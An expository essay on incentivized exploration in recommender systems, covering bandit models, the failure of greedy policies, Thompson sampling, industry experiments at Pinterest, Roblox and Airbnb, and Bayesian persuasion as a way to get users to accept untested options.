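# When AI recommenders should expose users to exploratory options, and who bears the cost

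## Why untested options need someone to try them first

A recommender system is software that picks a few options from a large stock to show a user, such as a film on Netflix, a restaurant on Yelp or a driving route on Waze. It bases its picks largely on what earlier users chose and how they liked it. A new option has no such record until somebody tries it. That person may get something worse than the system could have offered instead. If the option turns out to be good, most of the benefit goes to later users.

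Economists and computer scientists study this problem as incentivized exploration, a branch of game theory about how a system can use information or payments to get self-interested users to try untested options. Two papers founded the field. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, worked out what a planner who cares about total welfare should disclose to users who arrive one after another. Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, studied a recommender that deliberately over-recommends a new product to a fraction of its users. Hörner's employer, the Toulouse School of Economics, described such systems in *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018) as "better for everyone collectively, even when they put more strain on some individuals". One can calculate both the strain on some users and the benefit to the rest in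 a simple model.

### The bandit model

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In the recommender version, users arrive one at a time and each takes one option. The system observes how good that option was for that user, on a scale from 0 to 1, but nothing about the options the user passed over. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021), a book chapter on the theory, identifies this missing information as the reason exploration is necessary. If a driver who took one of two roads could also report how long the other would have taken, nobody would need to drive the other road to find out.

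Exploitation means recommending the option that looks best on the evidence so far. Exploration means recommending an option partly to learn how good it is, and a user who is given such an option is an explorer. Before any evidence arrives, the system and its users hold a prior, a set of probabilities for how good each option might be. An option's prior mean is its average value under those probabilities. Without the system's help, a user would take the default option, which in the simplest case is the one with the highest prior mean.

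The usual yardstick for a policy is regret, the total value lost compared with always choosing the best option. For two options with true average values μ₁ and μ₂ and a sequence of T users,

R(T) = T · max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[total value the T users receive].

The growth rate of regret matters most, because the average loss per user stays constant if regret grows in proportion to T but shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly. Good algorithms keep regret to roughly the square root of T even in the worst case.

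### An example with two options

Suppose option A is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.9, and option B, independently, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The prior means are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Each option's value is fixed and the same for every user, so a single trial reveals it. Each user chooses once and can see what all earlier users got.

The first user takes A, which has the higher mean, and so reveals its value. If A is worth 0.3, the second user prefers B, which has an expected value of 0.5, and tries it without prompting. If A is worth 0.9, B's expected value is 0.4 lower, so no later user ever tries it. B goes untried in half of all cases, and in half of those it is worth 1.

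| Value of A | Value of B | What users settle on | Loss per later user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | A, after one trial of B | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | A, with B untried | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | A, with B untried | 0.1 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.025 per user, which adds up to a regret of about 25 over a thousand users. A policy that sent the second user to B regardless of what the first user found would have a regret of 0.5, all from the first two users.

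If A has turned out to be worth 0.9, a user who tries B anyway expects 0.5 instead, an expected loss of 0.4. The actual result is either a gain of 0.1 or a loss of 0.9. Each later user gains 0.1 if B is worth 1 and otherwise keeps taking A, so each has an expected gain of 0.05. Eight later users exactly offset the explorer's expected loss, and with more than eight the group has an expected net gain. A thousand later users have a combined expected gain of 50.

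None of that 50 goes to the explorer, so self-interested users explore too little. Microsoft's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they'd really rather exploit)*, a plain-language post on this research, gives the example of a guest stuck in a hotel they can't wait to leave, whose bad review is useful only to other travellers. Foresight does not help much, because a user who thinks ahead would still rather let someone else go first.

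More openness would not solve the problem, since users in the example already see everything. Herding is a better-known and different failure, in which people copy each other because they can see what others chose but not what those others knew. Pooling that private knowledge would fix herding, but in the bandit problem a planner who had everyone's knowledge would still have to explore, because nobody yet has the missing information (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, *Bandit Social Learning*, 2023).

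### Why the greedy policy fails

When users see the full history and each picks the option that looks best, together they follow a greedy policy, which always exploits and never deliberately explores. Researchers had assumed for decades that this policy is inefficient, but Mark Sellke's general proof first appeared only in 2019, in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. For two options with values between 0 and 1, the probability that the greedy policy never tries the option with the lower prior mean is at least the gap between the two prior means. This holds whether or not outcomes are noisy.

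The proof tracks Z, the expected value of the first option minus that of the second, given everything users have seen so far. The greedy policy picks the second option only when Z falls below zero. New evidence moves Z up or down, but the expected change is always zero, because if people could expect an estimate to fall, they should already have lowered it. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

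We stop the process when the policy first picks the second option, or after the last user if it never does. By the optional stopping theorem, the average of Z at that moment equals its starting value, the gap between the prior means. In runs where the policy picks the second option, Z is at or below zero when we stop, so the runs where it never does must contribute at least the whole gap to the average. Z is at most 1 in those runs, so their total probability must be at least as large as the gap.

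In the example, Z starts at 0.1 and moves after the first user to either 0.4 or −0.2, which average to 0.1 as they should. The theorem guarantees at least a 10% chance that B goes untried, but the actual chance is 50%. The bound is loose because it allows for Z to be as high as 1 and doesn't account for how far below zero Z can fall.

When the priors are independent, evidence about option A gives no information about option B, so B is as likely to be excellent in the cases where it is never tried as in any others. Leaving B untried does no harm if it is bad, but users lose out if it is better than A. Slivkins shows that if the priors are independent and each has positive density over the whole range from 0 to 1, the greedy policy's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

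Noise can cause another kind of failure, in which users try the better option and then abandon it. Suppose the better of two films displeases its first viewer while the worse one pleases. A policy that goes by average ratings will then stay with the worse film permanently. Banihashem and colleagues proved that a substantial chance of failure can remain even after many initial samples, and even when users are moderately optimistic or pessimistic. The chance does fall exponentially as optimism grows, and a small share of optimists is enough to reduce regret considerably, because they explore for everyone else by continuing to try the neglected option.

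People also often choose more than once, which gives them their own reason to explore. In the example, a user with twenty choices left would try B immediately, even knowing that A is worth 0.9. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether this exploration adds up across users and removes the problem. In its model, each user makes a fixed number of choices between two options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. Every attempt takes a little effort, and users may skip a turn.

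Giving each user more choices does not solve the problem. For any number of choices per user and every prior the model allows, there is some chance that users give up on the better option after a limited number of trials, and regret again grows in proportion to time. This holds whether users care about the sum of their results, the best one (as when someone asks an AI system for several drafts of a CV and keeps one) or the worst one (as with autopilot-assisted driving). The result probably differs from the noise-free example because a run of bad luck can make the better option look so poor that another test isn't worthwhile for a user who makes only a few choices, and the next user starts from the same evidence.

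The model is very stylized, and "some chance" may be small. The result also depends on users seeing the full history. Still, it seems unwise for a platform to rely on its users' curiosity outside the special settings where a greedy policy does well.

### Exploring on purpose

The simplest deliberate exploration policy is epsilon-greedy, which picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the option that looks best so far. If there are only two options, A looks better than B, and ε is 10%, one user in twenty gets B. A constant ε keeps sending one user in twenty to B even after B has turned out to be worthless, so designers lower ε over time. This brings regret, the total value lost by not always choosing the best option, down to roughly T^(2/3) for T users. Methods that adjust their exploration to the evidence bring it down to roughly √T. For a million users, leaving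 aside constants and logarithmic factors, regret is about 10,000 with a declining ε and about 1,000 with the methods that adjust to evidence.

Thompson sampling is an adaptive method. For each user, the system draws a possible value for every option from that option's current probabilities and recommends the option with the highest draw. Once A has turned out to be worth 0.9, there is a 50% chance that the draw for B is 1, in which case the second user gets B. After a single trial of B, no uncertainty remains and exploration stops by itself.

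Under Thompson sampling, the prior determines how many users are shown an untested option, and a careless prior can expose too many of them to a weak one. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes this problem in the choice of game thumbnails at Roblox, a gaming platform. A common default prior gives a new item an average success rate of 50%, far above what most real items achieve. Large systems also tend to process feedback in batches, often two to eight hours apart, so a weak thumbnail keeps its inflated prior and continues to be shown until the next batch. Zhao and Zhao instead set the prior so that a new item's draw beats the current best item's with a chosen probability, which was 3% or 10% in a 20-day live test. What they call regretted impressions fell by up to 21%. Some of that drop may have another cause, because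 the comparison system also discarded its data on the existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived.

Both policies assume that users accept what the system gives them. A self-interested user who knows that A is worth 0.9 would refuse B. Much of the theory is therefore about incentive-compatible recommendations, meaning that following them is such a user's best choice.

### Who can carry the cost

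A hundred later users could cover the explorer's expected loss of 0.4 by giving up 0.004 each, and would still keep most of their expected gain of 0.05. Alternatively, all users could take turns exploring, so that each bears a small part of the loss and benefits from everyone else's exploration.

A platform can pay users to try untested options or give them discounts. It already bears some of the loss from exploration, because people who get less suitable recommendations use the service less. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, a Google study of one of the largest short-video services, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that recommending less certain content often lowers engagement in the short term. But engagement is the platform's measure, and it barely reflects what a single user loses, such as an evening wasted at a bad restaurant.

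Sellers and creators are the remaining candidates. A new restaurant benefits from getting its first customers and might pay to attract them with an opening discount. Creators can also suffer losses they never agreed to. Zhao and Zhao mention lost revenue and trust when the system keeps showing a poor thumbnail for a creator's game.

### Learning about an item and learning about a user

So far, "exploration" has meant learning how good an item is. Su and colleagues call this item exploration and distinguish it from user exploration, which introduces a person to content outside their known tastes. The two kinds of exploration also differ in who benefits.

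Item exploration mostly benefits people other than the users who try the new items, which makes the benefit hard to measure. In an ordinary experiment, the comparison group would also benefit from the explorers' discoveries. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the videos. One group's recommender reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, and a video stopped qualifying for these slots once it had received a set number of positive reactions. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group than in the comparison group went on to pass thresholds ranging from 10,000 to 10 million further positive reactions.

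To test whether users gain from a larger stock of videos, the same researchers hid a random part of the stock from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. We can reasonably infer that a growing stock has the opposite effect, but the experiment tested only a smaller one, and the researchers expect the gains to level off at some size.

Item exploration can also be wasteful when it shows new items to the wrong users. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used a large short-video service to test a filter that withholds a new video from anyone whose predicted satisfaction is far below the video's average. Exploratory showings fell by 20%, and the number of videos fit for general recommendation grew by 10%. At least on that service, some users had been shown videos they were unlikely to enjoy,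 and those showings had provided very little information.

With user exploration, by contrast, a system may know that a documentary is good but not whether a particular viewer likes documentaries, and no other viewer's trial can settle that. If B's value in the example depended on personal taste, the person who took the risk would get all the later gains of 0.05 and would need eight later visits to break even. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, argue that the benefit can come fairly soon. Their method gives the recommender extra credit in training whenever a user enjoys something from a topic new to them. They linked casual users becoming regular ones to recommendations that were both surprising and relevant, though part of that evidence is correlational.

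The user benefits from exploration only if the system acts on what it learns. *PIE* (2023) studied ways to explore people's interests on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. One group received exploratory videos, but the system did not use their reactions to improve its model. Engagement in that group fell by 0.53%.

In practice, one recommendation often both tests a new item and explores the user's interests. When Su and colleagues built a form of Thompson sampling into the ranking of videos, new videos received more positive reactions and the number of topics each user responded to rose by 1.25%. Regular users may recover part of what they lose from such recommendations, but someone who never returns after one visit recovers nothing from either kind of exploration.

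## Deciding whether to explore and how much

Exploration burdens somebody, so an operator should first find out whether the system can get the information without it. Ordinary differences between users may supply enough, or existing data may allow a good prediction. If not, the operator has to ask how much a trial could harm the person who gets it before adding up the overall harms and benefits.

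### Whether differences between users are enough

In the example with options A and B, the greedy policy failed because every user wanted the same thing. Real users differ, and a system usually knows something about them, such as their location or past purchases. Researchers call a bandit problem with such information a contextual bandit.

Suppose two restaurants differ only in how spicy their food is, and half of all diners like spice. A system that always exploits sends the spice lovers to the restaurant it estimates is spicier and everyone else to the other one. Because both restaurants get customers, complaints will soon reveal whether the system has mixed them up, without it ever sending diners to the restaurant that looked worse for them.

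Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that this can work more generally. In their model, a list of numbers x describes each user, and option i gives that user a value of x · βᵢ plus noise, where the weights βᵢ are unknown. The greedy policy estimates the weights by ordinary regression and gives each user the option with the highest predicted value. The proof needs a condition called covariate diversity. For some fixed λ₀ above zero and every direction u,

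λ_min( E[ x xᵀ · 1{xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, a measure of how much users vary in the direction in which they vary least. In other words, if we cut the population in two with any flat boundary through the origin, the users on each side must still vary in every direction. With two options, a greedy policy splits users along exactly such a boundary, wherever its current estimates happen to put it. Each option therefore keeps getting a minimum share of users, and those users differ enough for the regression to find the right weights. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of users, and no policy can achieve a slower rate.

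The guarantee has demanding conditions. It covers only two options, and it requires that users arrive independently from a fixed population and that values follow a linear formula or a standard variant such as logistic regression. With more options, Bastani and colleagues could show only that the greedy policy succeeds with some probability. The diversity condition also excludes cases where one option is better for everybody, because it implies that even the best possible policy gives each option to a constant share of users. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the example with A and B, or probably to most cases where a new item may be bad.

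Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) assumed much less variety in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*. They let an adversary choose the features as unhelpfully as possible, then added a small random disturbance of size σ. If the same weights apply to every option, evidence about one option carries over to the others, and the greedy policy learns without any initial data. Its regret is at most about √T/σ², ignoring the number of features and logarithmic factors, so halving the disturbance quadruples the bound. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) improved substantially on the √T rate.

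If each option has its own weights, the policy needs a "warm start" (some observations of every option before it begins). The number of observations needed doesn't grow with T, but Kannan and colleagues found simple cases in which a policy that starts with too few has a constant probability of regret proportional to T. So somebody has to try a truly new option a few times, and variety among users can only remove the need for exploration after that.

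In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) explain more generally how greedy policies get stuck. They attribute it to a "decoy", a possible state of the world in which an inferior option would be the best one and would produce the same results that users get from it now. If A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1, the decoy is the world where A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0. Users can't tell these two worlds apart by choosing A, however many times they try it. If they knew that the two values always added up to 1.9, trying A once would also reveal B's value, and there would be no decoy.

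Slivkins and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of possible worlds, the greedy policy succeeds when there is no decoy. When there is one, the policy can get stuck on it permanently, though the chance may be very small. Almost any sensible algorithm would also solve the problems without decoys. When the system knows users' features, the greedy policy can succeed or fail, and success appears to require both varied users and a formula with a limited number of unknown weights.

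Greedy policies have done better in experiments than the theory would suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and others in which the greedy policy outperformed a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. But these were ready-made datasets with a fixed list of options, and a platform that adds thousands of items a day has a harder problem. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) also cautions that this passive exploration may fail when conditions change, and that it is hard to check in practice whether users are varied enough for it to work.

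Bastani and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the Greedy-First algorithm. It starts with a greedy policy and keeps testing whether the data on each option are becoming varied fast enough for the estimates to converge. If they aren't, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. An operator could also respond by dropping the neglected option. Greedy-First seems a reasonable default when the set of options is stable and the system knows a lot about its users. It helps much less with new items, where recommenders most need exploration.

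### Whether existing data can stand in for a trial

An item that is new to one platform may have a long record elsewhere. On Pinterest, where users save images and products to themed boards, many merchants supply past sales data for the products they list. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how the company uses such data, together with the content of the item itself, to predict the share of showings that will get a positive reaction. The system then combines the prediction α with what users actually do:

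estimate = (αN + e) / (N + n),

where n is the number of showings so far, e is the number of positive reactions and N sets how many showings the prediction counts for. If the model predicts 4%, N is 200 and the first hundred showings get no reaction, the estimate falls to 2.7%.

A good prediction can greatly change how worthwhile a trial is. If A is worth 0.9 and B has a 50% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, a trial of B breaks even after eight later users. If a model put the chance at 10%, breaking even would take 80 later users, and at 1% it would take 890. Prediction helps mostly by identifying items that nobody needs to try.

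*OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction to choose cover photos for listings on Airbnb, the holiday rental platform. More than 90% of listing photos have never served as a cover, so there is no record of how guests respond to them as covers. Where records did exist, they were of little help because hosts who changed a cover photo often changed the price or description at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in clicks. Airbnb therefore collected five weeks of data from randomized trials and trained a model on the results.

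In an 18-day comparison, the photos the model chose got more clicks than those chosen by Thompson sampling, which started with eight weeks of earlier data. The gap roughly halved during the test, so Thompson sampling might have caught up in a longer test.

Airbnb's model makes each trial more informative but doesn't remove the need for trials. It can score an unseen photo only because guests have already reacted to many others. Given two photos, it picked the one with more clicks 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the host's choice, so it was wrong about a third of the time. The production system still chooses at random among the eligible photos 10% of the time.

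Language models are another possible source of predictions. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested their ability to explore and to exploit separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* Every model they studied was worse than a simple linear regression at picking the best option from past results, even when the true relationship wasn't linear. The models were more useful for suggesting what to try when there were a very large number of options with meaningful descriptions. These models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the finding about picking the best option may well be out of date. Better models should also suggest better options, but users would still have to try them.

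### How badly a trial could go

In the example, a bad result leaves the explorer 0.9 worse off, which might mean a dull evening. Suppose the bad result were instead an injury worth −20 on the same scale. The explorer's expected loss would rise from 0.4 to 10.4, but in this calculation 208 later users gaining 0.05 each would still offset it. With enough users, a service could justify almost any finite harm this way. An operator therefore has to decide which risks are acceptable for an explorer before adding up losses and gains.

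Whether to explore, and how much, depends heavily on whether users can undo or avoid the exploratory choice. A viewer can turn a film off after ten minutes, and someone looking at a list of five films can skip the untested one. A driver given a single route can do neither. In the most extreme cases, such as medical treatment and parole decisions, Kannan and colleagues describe exploration as sacrificing one person's well-being for the possible benefit of others. Bastani and colleagues note that an inappropriate advert can permanently lose a company a customer.

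Refusing to explore can hurt people too. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a predictive policing system gets information only from the areas where it sends officers. Kannan and colleagues note that other researchers have blamed a lack of exploration for unfairness in such systems. So high stakes are a reason to look for a safer source of information, but they aren't evidence that the current policy is harmless.

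Screening options before a trial can also reduce the risk. Airbnb uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to reject photos that could mislead guests, such as a picture of a nearby attraction. When Guy and colleagues replaced it with a simpler filter that used only the photo, 5.3 times as many unrepresentative photos got through.

### Measuring the cost and the return

The usual way to evaluate a change to a recommender is an A/B test, in which a random half of users gets the new version and the other half keeps the old one. In a 2023 study at Google, Su and colleagues observed that such tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative effects on engagement. To see why in the example, suppose A is worth 0.9 and a thousand users are split equally, with exploration switched on for only one half. The first user in that half tries B, and everyone after that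 can use the result.

| | Exploring half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the explorer | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected gain to later users | 24.95 | 25 |
| Net gain per user | 0.0491 | 0.05 |

Exploration leaves both halves of the A/B test about 0.05 per user better off than they would be without it. Yet the test would show exploration doing slight harm, about 0.0009 per user, because the comparison group gets the benefit without exploring, and the test measures only the loss from exploring.

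Su and colleagues avoided this by splitting the videos as well as the users. In seven days, the number of videos that reached one threshold of positive reactions rose by 119.4%, and the number that reached another rose by 58.5%.

The argument that exploration leaves users better off overall combines this result with the result of the four-week test that reduced the stock of videos. Exploration increases the amount of content that has an audience, and users are less satisfied when there is less content. Each step has good experimental support, but neither experiment measured whether the later gain in satisfaction outweighed what users lost during exploration.

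Wang and colleagues later used the split design to test their filter for new videos, and *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) applied a similar division of users and creators to a system that sends each new item to just 200 users. Pinterest considered the design but rejected it for three reasons. The company would have had to divide all its images, videos and products consistently across search and recommendations, which was too expensive. A test on a small percentage of the content can't show how users would respond to all of it. Users in such a test also get worse service, which limits how many tests can run at once.

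Gudmundsson and colleagues instead kept one group of users on content created before the experiment began. The other group could see new content but lost an equal amount of content at random, so both groups had the same number of items available. They found that better long-term retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. In 2025, access to new content increased shopping sessions by 18.5%, more than five times the gain for other sessions in North America. For successful sessions overall, the gain from new content was 24% larger in North America than a year earlier, and 49% larger in other countries.

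This is probably the best evidence so far that the gains from exploration can make up for the losses on a large platform, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. The comparison group saw no new content at all, and some new items would have found an audience without special treatment. Pinterest also corrected its ranking models' bias towards older items over the same period, which must account for some of the improvement.

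Such experiments take a long time, so Pinterest uses two quicker measures for everyday decisions. One is the number of new items that "graduate" by collecting enough positive reactions within a set number of days for their reaction rate to become predictable. The other is the number of positive reactions to items that haven't yet graduated or failed, which an ordinary A/B test can measure. Counting reactions is better than counting showings, because a system could increase showings by pushing new items on people who don't want them.

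Even then, more reactions may not mean better results for users. When Airbnb applied its photo model to all search results, clicks rose by 0.32%, but the number of people booking didn't increase significantly. The extra clicks mostly moved bookings from one listing to another. A version that chose photos to match what the guest had searched for, such as a pool, increased the number of people booking by 0.35%, although its effect on clicks wasn't significant.

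### Choosing the amount

*Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (Karzand and Bresler, 2025) studies how much to explore in a model where a fixed set of users like or dislike each item and nobody gets the same item twice. The best amount depends on how long the system will run, how many users it has, and how varied the users and items are. Trying to learn everyone's taste for everything is wasteful. Over a short period, the best policy leaves some types of item unexplored, much as B isn't worth trying when fewer than eight users remain.

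Few operators could calculate such an optimum for a real service. Pinterest uses a simple rule that gives each item a ranking bonus proportional to 1/√(1 + β · showings). The bonus shrinks as evidence about the item accumulates, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. If β is 0.01, the bonus falls to half its initial value after 300 showings. In search, Pinterest also scales the bonus by the item's relevance to the query, so new but irrelevant items get only a small bonus.

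Roblox controls the amount more directly, through the prior of a new game thumbnail. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues derive the prior that gives the newcomer a chosen probability ε of beating the current best thumbnail when Thompson sampling makes a draw for each. If both draws roughly follow a bell curve, the condition is

(q − m) / √(s²_new + s²_best) = z(ε),

where q is the new thumbnail's prior mean, m is the estimated success rate of the best one, and the two s² terms measure the uncertainty about each. The number z(ε) is the point on a standard bell curve with probability ε below it, which is −1.28 for 10% and −1.88 for 3%. The uncertainty depends on q as well, so the solution comes from a quadratic equation.

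Suppose the best thumbnail has succeeded in 5% of 10,000 showings, and the prior carries a tenth as much weight as that evidence, as it did in Roblox's live test. A new thumbnail then starts with a prior mean of about 4.1% if ε is 10%, or 3.7% if ε is 3%. Both are far below the common default of 50%.

The 20-day test randomized games instead of users, because everyone who sees a game's thumbnails contributes to the same estimates. The main measure, qualified play-through, was the share of showings that led to a play session above a minimum length. It rose by 0.20% with ε at 3% and by 0.19% with ε at 10%. Regretted impressions, the share of showings that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner, fell from 64.1% to 52.1% with ε at 3% and to 50.6% with ε at 10%. The version with more initial exploration spent slightly fewer showings on losing thumbnails, probably because it settled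 on a winner sooner.

In both versions, the new thumbnail won about 72% of the time. That is surprisingly high for a method meant to protect users from weak newcomers, and it suggests that new thumbnails at Roblox are often good. It also means that 3% was enough to find the good ones. Roblox still launched the 10% version, partly because it converged faster and partly because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt their new thumbnails weren't getting a fair trial. The choice of ε therefore depended to some extent on what creators wanted. By these figures, the larger share did players very little harm, though counting regretted impressions doesn't measure how much worse the losing thumbnails were.

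### How much novelty users accept

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, asked over 600 people to choose a film from a made-up streaming service. A panel on the page had five slots for recommendations, and the researchers filled from zero to five of them with random films. According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, an account by members of the team, one or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations, but many random films significantly lowered all three ratings.

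People also interacted much less with the panel when it held many random films, so too much exploration can leave the system with less to learn from.

The results are encouraging because random films are about the worst way to explore, and a real system would choose better candidates. But the participants used an invented service to pick one film and could easily ignore a bad suggestion. The study didn't test whether they would accept one or two weak suggestions every evening for a year. It also doesn't apply to systems that recommend a single option, where an exploratory option would be the only one the user sees.

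Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, looked for differences between users. They define exploration saturation as the level beyond which more exploration no longer improves a user's results:

∂E[U | E] / ∂E ≤ 0,

where E in the derivative is the level of exploration and U is how useful the recommendations are to that user. They ran four standard recommendation models on records of film ratings from MovieLens and music listening from Last.fm. They then grouped the resulting lists by how varied they were and checked how often a list contained the item that the user actually chose next.

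On the music data, one model's hit rate fell steadily as variety increased, while another's rose at first and then levelled off. On the film data, the curves were flatter and levelled off early. Users with short histories tended to reach saturation sooner, and Ayiku and colleagues conclude that giving every user the same level of exploration can disadvantage some of them.

This evidence is limited because nobody in the study received the recommendations. A list of unfamiliar films counts as a failure if the user went on to watch a familiar one, even if they would have enjoyed the films on the list. The method also places a user's saturation point at the first level where the hit rate does not rise. For someone with only a few recorded choices, chance could easily produce an early dip, which may account for part of the difference between users with short and long histories.

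*Exploration on Demand* (2025) supports the same conclusion, but it used a language model in place of real users. The model chose the exploratory list in 38% to 48% of cases for users with short histories and in 61% to 73% for those with long ones. Regular users may be more open to novelty because they have seen more of the familiar items and have more reason to trust the service. If so, newcomers are less open to exploration, even though they are the users whose tastes operators most need to learn. A cautious operator could limit newcomers to one or two exploratory items per list and test higher levels on regular users, monitoring how each group responds.

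### Signs of too little and too much exploration

Too little exploration is hard to notice because the usual figures can look healthy. In the example, users who never try B get 0.9 every time, and the operator won't learn from complaints that they could have had 1. To detect the problem, an operator has to look at what happens to new items. Pinterest compares how many little-tested items enter each stage of its recommender with how many reach the top results. On one part of the site, new items reached the final ranking about as often as old ones but then mostly dropped out of the top positions, so the company began working on its ranking models.

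Another warning sign is that the same established sellers or creators keep most of the attention. After Pinterest changed its system, the number of content providers with more than a set share of engagement rose by 99% in a year. Even plentiful data on a neglected option can also be too uniform to support a reliable estimate, and Greedy-First tests for this.

Too much exploration usually shows up sooner than too little, as people click on fewer recommendations or stop using the service. Averages can hide this when only some users are affected, so newcomers are worth checking separately. Operators should also check whether extra trials still turn up more good items. At Roblox, raising the exploration rate (ε) from 3% to 10% did not turn up more of them.

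A system may also keep testing items after it has enough evidence to judge them. Pinterest stops exploring an item once even an optimistic estimate of its reaction rate, the upper end of a confidence range, falls below a threshold. The filter that Wang and colleagues tested applies a similar rule to individual users, with a cut-off two standard deviations below a video's average satisfaction. That margin is wide when little is known about the video, so the filter blocks few people at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates.

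## Getting users to explore by recommendation alone

An operator who has decided to explore still needs users to accept its recommendations. In the example, a user who knows that A is worth 0.9 will refuse B, which has an expected value of only 0.5. But if only the system knows what A is worth, a recommendation for B could mean either that A turned out badly or that the system is exploring, and a user who can't tell which may do best to accept.

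Kremer and colleagues report that Waze's president admitted the company sometimes recommended a route precisely because it had no information about that route. They add that Waze has to be very careful how often it does this, or it will lose users.

Economists study this kind of influence as Bayesian persuasion, a theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011. One party has information and another has to make a choice. The informed party can't change the options or pay for a particular choice, but it can commit in advance to a rule about what it will disclose in each situation. The other party knows the rule and uses it to interpret each message. Slivkins gives the example of a prosecutor, who can choose which evidence to look for, and a judge, who decides based on that evidence.

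### Persuading the second user

Suppose the first user has tried A and only the system has seen the result. The system follows a rule that the second user knows. If A is worth 0.3, it recommends B. If A is worth 0.9, it recommends A or B with equal probability.

| Value of A | Recommendation | Probability | Second user's expected gain or loss compared with taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B | 50% | +0.2 |
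| 0.9 | B | 25% | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | A | 25% | 0 |

A recommendation for A can only mean that A is worth 0.9, so the user takes it. A recommendation for B comes from the case where A is worth 0.3 two times out of three. Given that recommendation, A's expected value is ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.5, the same as B's, and the user is just indifferent. If indifferent users accept, someone tries B in 75% of cases, compared with 50% when users see everything. (If they don't, the system can weight the coin very slightly towards A.)

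No other rule can do better. Whatever the system discloses, the user's possible estimates of A must average out to the prior mean of 0.6. A message that gets the user to take B has to bring the estimate down to at least 0.5, and no other message can raise it above 0.9. If p is the probability of sending the first kind of message, the best case is

0.5p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.6,

which gives p = 0.75. The general formula in Slivkins's chapter is (v_H − μ_A) / (v_H − μ_B), where v_H is the higher of A's two possible values and the μs are the prior means.

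Only users in the middle row of the table lose out. The system has already recorded A's value as 0.9, but it sends them to an option worth 0.4 less on average. Their only compensation is that the same rule would have gained them 0.2 if A had been worth 0.3. Before anyone knows A's value, the possible loss and gain cancel out, so the second user can expect 0.6, the same as from choosing A without advice. The second user could have expected 0.7 if the system had disclosed A's value, so exploration uses up the whole benefit that this user would have got from the first user's experience.

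Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, suggest viewing such a policy as a fairness guarantee. Users can always ignore the advice, so nobody's expected result is worse than with the default option. The guarantee is true but fairly weak. It compares users with people who know nothing, although the system could have informed them, and it holds only on average over cases that the user can't tell apart. The system could have predicted that someone in the middle row would do badly.

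### Why a bare recommendation is enough

In the standard theory, star ratings or excerpts from reviews can't persuade more people than a bare recommendation such as "take B". Whatever messages a system uses, it can replace each one with the name of the option that a user would choose after reading it, and users will still make the same choice. Suppose that one star for A and two stars for A would both lead users to choose B, so the system recommends B in both cases. A user who sees that recommendation knows that the system would otherwise have sent one of those two ratings. B is the better choice after either rating, so it is also the better choice for a user who doesn't know which one it was.

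Economists call this argument the revelation principle. It lets a designer ignore every policy except those that name an option and add nothing else, provided that the recommendations are incentive-compatible:

E[value of i − value of j | the system recommends i] ≥ 0 for all options i and j.

With two options, the designer only has to check that users would follow a recommendation for B. A is better on average, so if B looks at least as good as A when B is recommended, A must look at least as good as B when A is recommended.

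The argument makes the strong assumptions that users work out probabilities correctly and care only about their expected result, and that the system knows what they believe. The next section discusses the last of these. Slivkins notes that real people may dislike risk, resent being singled out for exploration, or refuse to follow advice that comes without reasons. If so, supporting evidence could make a recommendation more persuasive in practice, even though it has no effect in the model.

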